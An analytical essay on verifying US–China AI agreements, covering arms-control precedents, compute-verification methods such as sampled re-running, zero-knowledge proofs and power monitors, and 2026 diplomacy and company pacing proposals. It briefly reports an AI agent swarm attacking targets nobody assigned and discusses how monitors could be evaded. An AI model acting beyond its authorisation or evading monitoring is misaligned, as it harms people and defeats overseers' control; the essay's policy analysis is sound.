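Friendly relations could produce both strong verification and good compliance, in which case verification might contribute little to compliance. In their study of 128 agreements, Wan and colleagues concluded that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides are highly vulnerable. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) reject the trust requirement, arguing that a state can negotiate without trusting its rival to comply, as long as it believes the rival also sees a benefit in the deal.

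Their main example is the INF Treaty, which the superpowers negotiated during a tense period. The example is imperfect because relations had begun to improve by the time they signed. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 shows more clearly that good relations do not guarantee strong verification. The United States and Russia signed it when relations were relaxed, in a decade that produced no new agreements with verified compliance.

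Egel and Vaynman also argue that a violation need not end a treaty or prevent the next one. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was violating SALT II and the missile-defence treaty. Many Americans wanted to withdraw from those agreements before making new ones, but the United States negotiated the INF Treaty and began talks on START I while the violations were unresolved. Syria's use of chemical weapons and North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT did not lead many other states to do the same. This is compatible with Kaplow's argument, because a few violations that other states publicly condemn are very different from widespread cheating.

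A treaty can be worth keeping even while one party is breaking it. The United States had doubts about Russian compliance with the Open Skies Treaty from at least 2010, but information from the treaty's flights helped it respond to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014. It could show that information to allies and adversaries without exposing its intelligence sources. It lost this advantage when it left the treaty.

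If withdrawal is the only response to cheating, punishing the cheat destroys the agreement. Egel and Vaynman therefore favour treaties with milder responses built in. American and Soviet negotiators set up joint commissions to discuss conduct that might break a treaty, beginning with the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The Iran deal allowed other parties to reimpose sanctions without leaving it, and to lift them if Iran returned to compliance. Such provisions cannot keep a party in an agreement it no longer wants. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to its limits.

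## Engineering work: what records of AI computing can show

A finished training run leaves less evidence than nuclear work. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium or sample dust from a wall years later, but a training run leaves only a model, some logs and an electricity bill, most of which the operator holds. Inspectors therefore need records that the operator makes during the run and cannot secretly change afterwards. Engineers can already make such records for small amounts of computing, but most methods for the largest data centres have only been designed or tested in the laboratory.

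### Adding up the operations

Suppose that, under the declaration agreement, a state reports a data centre with 100,000 AI chips. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over 30 days the chips average 40% of that speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data. The total is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations.

The work the state declares for the month has to add up to this figure. If its logs account for only 9.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about 10²⁵ are missing, which is enough for a training run at the EU's threshold.

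The average speed is the least certain figure in the calculation. If the chips actually averaged 44%, the state could run another 10²⁵ operations and its records would still appear consistent. Inspectors therefore have to check how heavily the chips were used as well as how many there are. They also have to check that each declared job was what the operator says it was. Existing laws leave much of this checking to developers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that rules in the EU, the United States and China require companies to report on their own systems, and that this is no substitute for outside checks.

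*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, divides verification into four tasks. Two concern declared work, and involve checking whether the operator produced its models and outputs as it claims and whether they have the properties that the rules require. The other two are detecting undeclared work in known data centres and detecting it in hidden ones.

### Commitments and signatures

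A cryptographic commitment fixes a record now so that somebody can check it later. The operator puts a file through a hash function, a public calculation that turns data of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to find a second file with the same one. The operator gives the hash to an inspector and keeps the file. If the inspector later asks for the file, she recalculates the hash and checks that it matches the one she was given.

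An operator with a million log entries can hash them in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until a single fingerprint remains. To reveal one entry, the operator supplies that entry and about 20 of the intermediate fingerprints. The inspector can then confirm that the entry was in the original log without seeing any other entries.

A commitment shows that a record has not changed since a certain moment, but not that the record was true, since an operator can commit to a false record. An attestation, which is a signed statement, at least shows who made the claim. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes statements that list the data, code, and type of chip used to make a model, along with the start and end times, and tie these details to the fingerprint of the finished file. Anyone who downloads the file can check that the claims refer to that exact version.

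A company's signature on a record shows only that the company vouches for it. A signature that a chip produces automatically is stronger evidence, and some chips on sale can already produce one through confidential computing. The chip runs a program in a protected, encrypted area of memory and signs a statement of which code it loaded. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that users still have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, that protection against someone with physical access is limited, and that current versions are generally impractical for the largest models. The research institute MIRI, in its *Summary* (2026), also doubts that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

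A bank that rents a server from a cloud company can tolerate these weaknesses. They are much more serious in the running example, where the suspected party owns the chips and can keep them in a locked building for years. China would also have to trust chips that American companies designed.

### Re-running a random sample

After the operator commits to its log, the inspector picks entries at random and has a trusted computer repeat the work they describe. The operator has to commit first because, if it knew the sample in advance, it would need to make only those entries true.

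If 1% of the entries are false, the chance that n random checks will find at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 95% for 300 checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter example, in which 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing false entries that make up 0.1% of the log. These chances don't depend on the length of the log, so 300 checks work as well for a billion entries as for a million. Repeating 300 jobs out of a million equal ones adds only 0.03% to the total computing.

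Deterrence may need even fewer checks. In the repeated game with d = 0.9, a state complied if its rival had an 11% chance of noticing a breach and was certain to respond if it did. If cheating meant falsifying 1% of the log, twelve checks per period would give the rival that chance.

A cheat would prefer to hide a large training run behind one false entry rather than many. If one entry out of 10,000 is false, 300 random checks have only a 3% chance of finding it, however large the run it conceals. Inspectors can instead sample by the amount of computing, so that a job twice as large is twice as likely to be picked. A secret run that used 10% of the data centre's computing would then have a 95% chance of being picked within 29 checks.

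Repeating the work is harder than choosing which work to repeat. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a calculation that returns 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another because the two chips round numbers differently. Such differences accumulate over a long training run. *SciCheck* (2026) adds that two honest runs with different random starting points produce different, equally valid models, so an inspector has no single correct answer to compare with. But a few training steps repeated from a committed starting state and a committed sequence of data give the same result apart from small rounding differences, so inspectors would repeat short segments instead of whole runs.

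Even small differences between results can cause false alarms. If honest work fails the comparison once in a thousand times, an honest operator has a 26% chance of being accused in a round of 300 checks. Engineers can force chips to give identical results, but this adds work. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts the added work at 1.6 to 8.2% of the training effort for a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on eight chips. Some ways of dividing a larger model among chips would add considerably more until somebody writes new software for them.

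*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a procedure for investigating a mismatch, which could be caused by cheating, a fault in the checking software or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. Under this procedure, which the parties would agree on in advance, they would disclose more and more information until they could tell whether the mismatch came from error or malice.

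### Proving a claim while hiding the data

To repeat a piece of training, the inspector's computer needs the data, the code and the model, which an operator most wants to protect. Cryptographers can avoid this disclosure with a zero-knowledge proof, which *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) defines as a proof that lets someone check that a claim is correct without learning anything else about the hidden data.

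A classic illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind inspector. She holds the balls behind her back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the operator whether she did. An operator who can see the difference always answers correctly, while one who is guessing would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the inspector is almost certain that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

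*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts proofs about AI computing into three kinds. The first shows that a particular model produced a particular answer. The second shows that every step of a training run used the committed data and followed the stated procedure. The third shows one property of the training, for example that the finished model reaches a claimed score on test data that the auditor chose. The work needed for the third kind doesn't grow with the length of the run.

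The main obstacle is the time a proof takes. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, report that a full proof can take hundreds of seconds for one answer from a model with billions of parameters. They propose a faster method, in which the operator commits to all the intermediate results and reveals a few along randomly chosen paths through the calculation. As with sampling a log, checking only some of the results gives up some certainty.

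Training is more demanding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a system for fine-tuning, a light form of further training, that takes about 250 seconds to prove one step for a 13-billion-parameter model. A million such proofs, one after another, would take almost eight years. The researchers' own design avoids most of this work by proving only steps that an auditor picks at random. The operator commits to intermediate results during training, and devices on the network record the traffic between machines as independent evidence. The researchers estimate that their design would add 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run, and that a proof of concept would take about 36 months.

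Nobody has yet built the system, so these are targets more than findings. The design also leaves out models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, and runs spread over several data centres. Much of the current progress in AI comes from the first two.

Two governments could instead build a data centre where they run checks together. Harack and colleagues propose one that both governments have inspected and that runs only programs they have agreed on. Each program would take in the operator's data and output the answer to one question. If the answer is yes or no, it reveals at most one bit, so the answers to 300 checks reveal at most 300 bits. An AI evaluator could handle vaguer questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that AI systems able to examine secret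 data and report only a harmless result are one to four years away, if developers can make them hard to manipulate.

None of these methods hides the claim being proved, so a proof of how many operations a country used still reveals something about its strength. The methods also do not show whether the country carried out other runs.

### Watching the chips from outside

An inspector who samples a log can check only the runs recorded in it. To find a run that the state left out, inspectors need to measure something that undeclared work would also affect, such as a data centre's electricity use.

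In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much computing an operator could hide from an inspector who had only a perfect power meter. They used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips and expressed the hidden computing as a share of the chips' full capacity for the declared kind of work. In the worst case the share was 1.16, so the meter could rule out almost nothing. Energy use per operation varies too much for the inspector to infer the number of operations from total energy use. The share fell to 0.059 when the inspector could also repeat the declared work under the same conditions and the operator faced other restrictions.

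At full speed, the 100,000 chips in the example could perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a month, so 5.9% of their capacity is about 1.5 × 10²⁵. That is too little for a hidden run at California's threshold but enough for one at the EU's. The comparison is rough, because the share depends on the chips and the workload, and Kimpson and colleagues made every uncertain assumption in the cheat's favour. It still shows that power data and re-running are much more useful together than separately.

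Power data also help show what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. Their software distinguished training from inference (using a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The chip's own sensors offer similar information without an added probe. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a detector that uses these sensors and tests it on 152 workloads, 59 of which were disguised training. However, the operator controls the software that reports the sensor readings and could falsify them more easily than readings from an inspector's probe.

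Both detectors learned from examples of training, and a new disguise might look different from those examples. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learned only from recordings of the current while an H200 was idle or doing declared inference. It raised an alarm whenever the current looked unlike those recordings. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

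These are the best measured results so far, but they come from one chip running a model with 168 million parameters, more than 2,000 times smaller than Meta's Llama 3.1. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off thousands of monitors together. But false alarms might also occur together if a change in the weather or a software update affected every chip in the building.

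An alarm from this monitor means only that the work was undeclared, not that it was training, let alone a violation. When the chip did harmless scientific-style calculations that nobody had declared, the monitor was in alarm almost the whole time. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation rather than straight to an accusation.

The monitor's accuracy also depends on its underlying recordings. If they omit a permitted kind of work, the monitor will usually raise constant false alarms, which the inspectors will notice. If the operator corrupts the recordings, the monitor may miss real training. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly test the monitor with work they know to be training.

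Another approach, designed by Cankaya and colleagues, is to put a device on every connection between a data centre and the outside world that takes fingerprints of all the traffic. Inspectors would receive only the fingerprints, but could later pick some at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Each side would rely on its own processors, and an optical splitter would give the operator a copy of the same beam of light, so it could see everything that left for the inspectors. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for some months. The system should make it very hard to get a secretly trained model out through the cables, but it would not prevent the secret training inside the building.

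Engineers are now testing some of this equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes Amodo's own pilot, which combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200 chips. It also describes a testbed at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team of attackers decides what to test and publishes the results, including the failures. Such testing should produce more convincing evidence than a developer's own trials, but the article gives no error rates for either project.

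### Looking for undeclared data centres

Sensors can't help in a building that inspectors don't know about. The most direct check for hidden chips is to subtract the number inspectors have found from the number factories have made. Such counts miss some chips and exclude some types. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips and leave open whether someone could break an agreement by using consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors.

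Inspectors must also check that a chip stays where its owner registered it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares two ways to do this. In a video walkthrough, an auditor directs someone with a camera through the data centre. This method is fairly established but exposes a good deal of the site. In the newer method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A delay can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer. The test reveals almost nothing else about the site.

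*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups ten methods by how much cooperation they require from the country under suspicion. Satellite images and other intelligence require little or none, so they are especially useful for detecting hidden sites. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the example data centre needs 140 megawatts, and the power lines and cooling equipment for that are hard to conceal. A site with 5,000 chips would need only 7 megawatts and look much like any other industrial building. In 90 days it could still perform 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold.

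People may notice activity that satellites miss. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China each keep their own intelligence effort, receive everything the joint inspectorate learns, and protect whistleblowers, with asylum if necessary. If a secret project employed 200 people, and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 87%.

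That calculation is probably too optimistic, because a government would choose loyal staff, watch them closely and perhaps tell most of them very little. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet it ran for well over a decade before a senior scientist defected. Governments still have good reason to fear that a whistleblower will expose them, but the absence of whistleblowers is weak evidence that a rival has nothing to hide.

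### Combining the methods

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published in July 2025, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification for work that uses thousands of chips for several months:

1. security features inside the chips
2. network taps
3. sensors that measure power and other physical signals, with re-running of declared work
4. whistleblower programmes
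5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence.

In their view, a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance without the others, but several are useful because each may fail. If each layer had a 30% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, six together would have an 88% chance. If they all failed for the same reason, six would be no better than one. The last three layers depend on people who know about the violation, so a small and loyal team could weaken all three at once. More layers also produce more false alarms. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm per inspection period, an innocent state would face at least one in more than a quarter of periods.

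Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every implementation problem they identified, but many of the solutions depend on equipment that nobody had built or seriously tested against attack. They expect that states could get around the three technical layers until much more research is done. The other three layers could start much sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work.

Harack and colleagues, also writing in July 2025, similarly judged that governments could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but thought they could do so after five years of serious effort. Detecting and responding to emergencies in AI computing might become verifiable in the same time. Detailed rules for AI in weapons would remain difficult to verify, because the systems are mobile and armies would not let a rival examine them. Their conclusion about data centres is stronger because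 they assumed that algorithms may improve quickly and that developers will be able to train a large model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. Inspections and interviews fit best under oversight, re-running and zero-knowledge methods under proof, and chip features and network taps under infrastructure. The paper, too, stresses that the methods differ widely in maturity. In the table, "deployed" means in ordinary use somewhere, "demonstrated" means someone has made the method work on a small scale, and "proposed" means the complete method exists mainly as a design.

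| Method | Status in late 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments and signed software records | Deployed in ordinary computing | Proof that the records are true and complete |
| Confidential computing | Deployed commercially | Capacity for the largest models, security against the chips' owner |
| Re-running sampled work | Demonstrated in prototypes | Reliable repetition on large clusters |
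| Current sensors | Demonstrated on single chips | Tests on many chips at once |
| Zero-knowledge proof of one answer | Demonstrated up to 13 billion parameters | Speed |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a whole large training run | Proposed | A working system |
| Network taps for whole data centres | Proposed, with a pilot on one rack | Results against determined attackers |
| Data centre that both governments trust | Proposed | An agreed design and site |
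| Locating chips by signal delay | Proposed for treaty use | Trusted servers near the chips |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Deployed in other fields | Evidence of how often they would succeed |

The methods that would answer the hardest questions are therefore not yet ready for governments to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that most international proposals assume technology that does not yet exist at the necessary standard, including meters inside chips and proof that a training run obeyed the rules. Adding equipment to existing data centres would be faster than waiting for new chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that custom chips for verification would take six to ten years, at least twice as long as their own proposal. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* aims for a system that governments could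 install within weeks or months, for less than 10%, and ideally 1%, of the cost of the computers it monitors.

### What a count of operations misses

Even a perfect count of operations would measure only the compute used, not the capability it produced. Suppose developers need only a third as much compute each year for the same capability, which is the slowest rate in *The Closing Window*. In two years, the 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations that inspectors could miss would then produce the capability that takes 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations now. Inspectors would have to become nine times more precise over that period to stay as useful as they are now.

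A researcher can find a better algorithm through a series of small experiments that fall below any threshold, which leaves little for a sensor to measure. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how governments might monitor the research itself. It acknowledges that others could misuse such monitoring, and that publishing the methods might help people evade them. Monitoring research would also bring inspectors much closer to a country's scientists and their unpublished ideas than counting chip-hours does.

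A monitor that distinguishes training from inference also becomes less informative when models gain capability by reasoning for longer. A state could declare all its inference truthfully and still use it for something its rival fears. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that compute totals are not enough, and proposes capturing evidence of every calculation a model performs and screening a random sample. This would make it possible to check which models a state was using and for what purpose. The state would also have to keep its confidential data ready for examination, which it might refuse to do for military work.

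Inspectors could instead test directly what the declared models can do. MIRI points out that the science of such tests is young and that AI is advancing faster than testing methods, although an agreement that slowed AI development might let those methods catch up.

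## Conduct so far: what governments and companies have disclosed and agreed

By early December 2026 the United States and China had not agreed on any limit to AI development, so equipment for checking such a limit was not yet useful. American officials often blame China for this, but their statements are weak evidence about the real obstacle. A government could say its rival would never stop whether it was willing to stop if the rival did or intended to race regardless. Each government's offers, requests and refusals are better evidence.

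### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Liu (2026) compared the American and Chinese accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that the two governments meant different things by stability. The summit also produced new channels for dialogue, though the introduction to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called their promise uncertain. Fudan University (2026) thought the summit had given AI a more practical place in the two countries' talks.

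In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents that might affect national security. At their Washington summit that week, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for such incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese State Council's version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, uses "AI" throughout. This difference is trivial, but inspectors would need a single text that both sides had agreed on.

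A channel of this kind could still prevent a disaster. Citing unnamed sources, TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) describes an episode from spring 2026 in which an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly suggested that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. American personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials rechecked the report and found that AI had generated at least part of it. China would have seen the boarding as an unprovoked attack. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, private errors of this kind can trap rivals in conflict, and a quick call might correct them. However, each government decides what to report, and may well keep quiet about the incidents that embarrass it most.

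Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the dialogue and the channel have no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. She classes them as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation) rather than arms control.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described their agreement in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second promise is much narrower, since it would exclude most military uses of AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*,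 reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Checking compliance would be difficult even with full access, because a log could record that an officer approved a strike but not whether the officer had enough time or information to refuse.

None of the three summits is known to have produced any verification. This fits two explanations equally well. Verification may be the obstacle, because governments that cannot check on each other will make only promises that would do them little harm if the other side broke them. Or the governments may not want a limit. During the test-ban talks, Washington and Moscow argued for years about the number of inspections because they had a ban to discuss. In 2026 neither government appears to have proposed a limit on AI development, so neither has had to decide whether to accept inspectors.

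### What officials say stands in the way

Vice President JD Vance came closest to describing an assurance problem. In May 2025 Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked him whether the US government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. He feared pausing alone, which gives the payoff S in the earlier games. Reliable evidence that China had also paused would address that fear.

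Other statements suggest that verification would not be enough. In September 2026 Vance said that AI companies' requests for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). He wanted rules that dealt with the risks while keeping the United States ahead of China (IANS, 2026, *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*). An agreement that preserved an American lead would give China less reason to sign. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and Lonergan quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Somebody who believes that puts a very high value on T, the payoff from going ahead while the other side holds back.

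Xi has sounded more favourable to cooperation than Trump. In Shenzhen he called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But Xi's call does not commit China to a limit or to inspections. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that many Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Chinese experts in Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) argue that Americans who want to slow AI down and those who don't both want to contain China.

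In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over chips and export controls remained after the summit. A government has less need of an agreement with its rival if it expects to win by denying that rival chips.

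### Companies that want to slow down together

Some of the people building AI now favour restraint. More than 1,300 employees signed a letter in July 2026. In September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed no laboratory had solved AI alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common and that governments would make international coordination a top priority.

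Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote in an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that he saw no way to persuade authoritarian countries to stop developing AI, because it was so valuable and nothing could enforce an agreement. But in September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked targets that nobody had told it to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

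Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei warned that some coordination in the second step would be legally difficult and need government support. The law may therefore block an agreement among American companies even if they all want it and evaluators could check it.

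According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), one group found in November that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had committed to admitting evaluators, not to slowing down alone, so it had not broken a promise. Its acceleration also reveals little about its motives. A company willing to slow down if its rivals did would keep going until they did, and so would a company that wanted only its rivals to slow down.

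Anthropic has said openly that it wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, which complicates a deal with China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, calls that lead essential. Amodei's September essay similarly presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead. A Chinese official who read both could reasonably conclude that Anthropic wanted to slow the race but still wanted the United States to win it.

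### Limits on what, exactly?

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), from The Next Web, reports that they suggested Pachocki's idea of using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about 10, and better models have lower scores.

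Perplexity is attractive for verification because it is a single number that an outsider could calculate by running the model on a secret set of texts. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For instance, a developer could train a model to predict text slightly worse while keeping its other skills intact.

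Kaplan also expected a perplexity limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out long tasks without making it better at predicting text. The proof system designed by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues does not cover this stage, so a perplexity limit might shift progress into work that is harder to verify, much as SALT I shifted competition from launchers to warheads.

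The two companies disagree about whether perplexity is a good measure of danger, so even perfectly honest records of it would not settle the dispute. Kaplan's decision to publish Anthropic's figures is a start, and researchers could make further progress by checking how well perplexity predicts performance on hard tasks.

### What outside evaluators can see

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any slowdown commitment verifiable. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights his concession that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". This disclosure again has the problem of completeness, because outsiders can't easily notice what a company has left out.

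In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access like that of its employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. In Amodei's plan, such evaluators check whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

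| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff, while other evaluators get less | Four organisations, each within an agreed scope |
| Who decides what to publish | METR, with no company veto | The assessors |
| What the company may remove or delay | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

METR's review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, also from October, shows what access can add. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR also doubted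 that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

Someone who read only the public version would therefore have thought better of Anthropic's monitoring than METR did. Readers now know METR's conclusion but still cannot examine the examples behind it, so they have to trust METR's judgement. This is a reasonable compromise as long as evaluators can say when a redaction hides something important. Delays are a bigger problem if evaluators find a breach that others need to respond to quickly.

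Because METR works inside both companies, it could in principle tell each that the other was keeping an agreement without revealing either's secrets. China would have little reason to trust those assurances, because METR and the companies it reviews are all American. The arrangements are a good model for a deal between American companies, but at most they would be practice for a deal between governments.

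### Who learned from whose models

The United States and China already have one serious dispute about AI conduct, and neither accepts the other's evidence. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products.

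An American company can see which accounts sent its model millions of questions, but not always who was behind them, because a customer may be reselling access or acting for someone else. It also can't see whether the answers ended up in another company's training data. The Chinese developer could show what it trained on, but only by opening some of its most valuable files. A developer that had committed to its training data in advance could let a neutral examiner search the data for the American model's answers. The search could still miss answers that the developer had reworded or left out of the commitment.

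Better evidence might not end the dispute over distillation. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. If they see nothing wrong with it, proof that it happened will not embarrass them. The two governments would first need to agree on a rule.

They also disagree about how much distillation mattered. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Logs could show how many answers a company had used, but measuring how much those answers improved its model would require retraining the model without them.

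### The case against any agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that better records would not rescue an AI agreement. They first argue that AI is a general-purpose capability, like an industrial base, whereas arms control works by counting weapons and capping the number. The same model might help a lawyer, a phishing scammer and a protein designer in a single day, and an inspector would find the same inventory each time. They think countries really compete over computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and that inspections or ceilings cannot control any of these. In an end note, they disclose that Claude 4.7, an Anthropic model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, and that the section's ideas came from a conversation with the model.

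Their second argument is that China would cheat. They expect that American courts and institutions would make American companies obey a treaty, but that the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in leading models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain by speeding up while everyone else slowed down. They cite Germany after the First World War, which broke the Treaty of Versailles with the knowledge of the other parties, who lacked the political will to respond.

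Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, cloud access, software and talent, rather than make an agreement. They cite estimates that Western control of the key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and with proper policies they expect it to be near the longer end of that range.

The first argument is strong against a treaty that bans military AI but much weaker against the declaration agreement, which covers every large training run whatever its purpose. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on keeping track of chips. They describe how Singapore charged three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted chips, and how a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking such chips through cloud services. If governments can't trace chips well enough to police a treaty, some chips will get past export controls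 too. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that imperfect export controls still slow China down, whereas a poorly enforced treaty might let it win.

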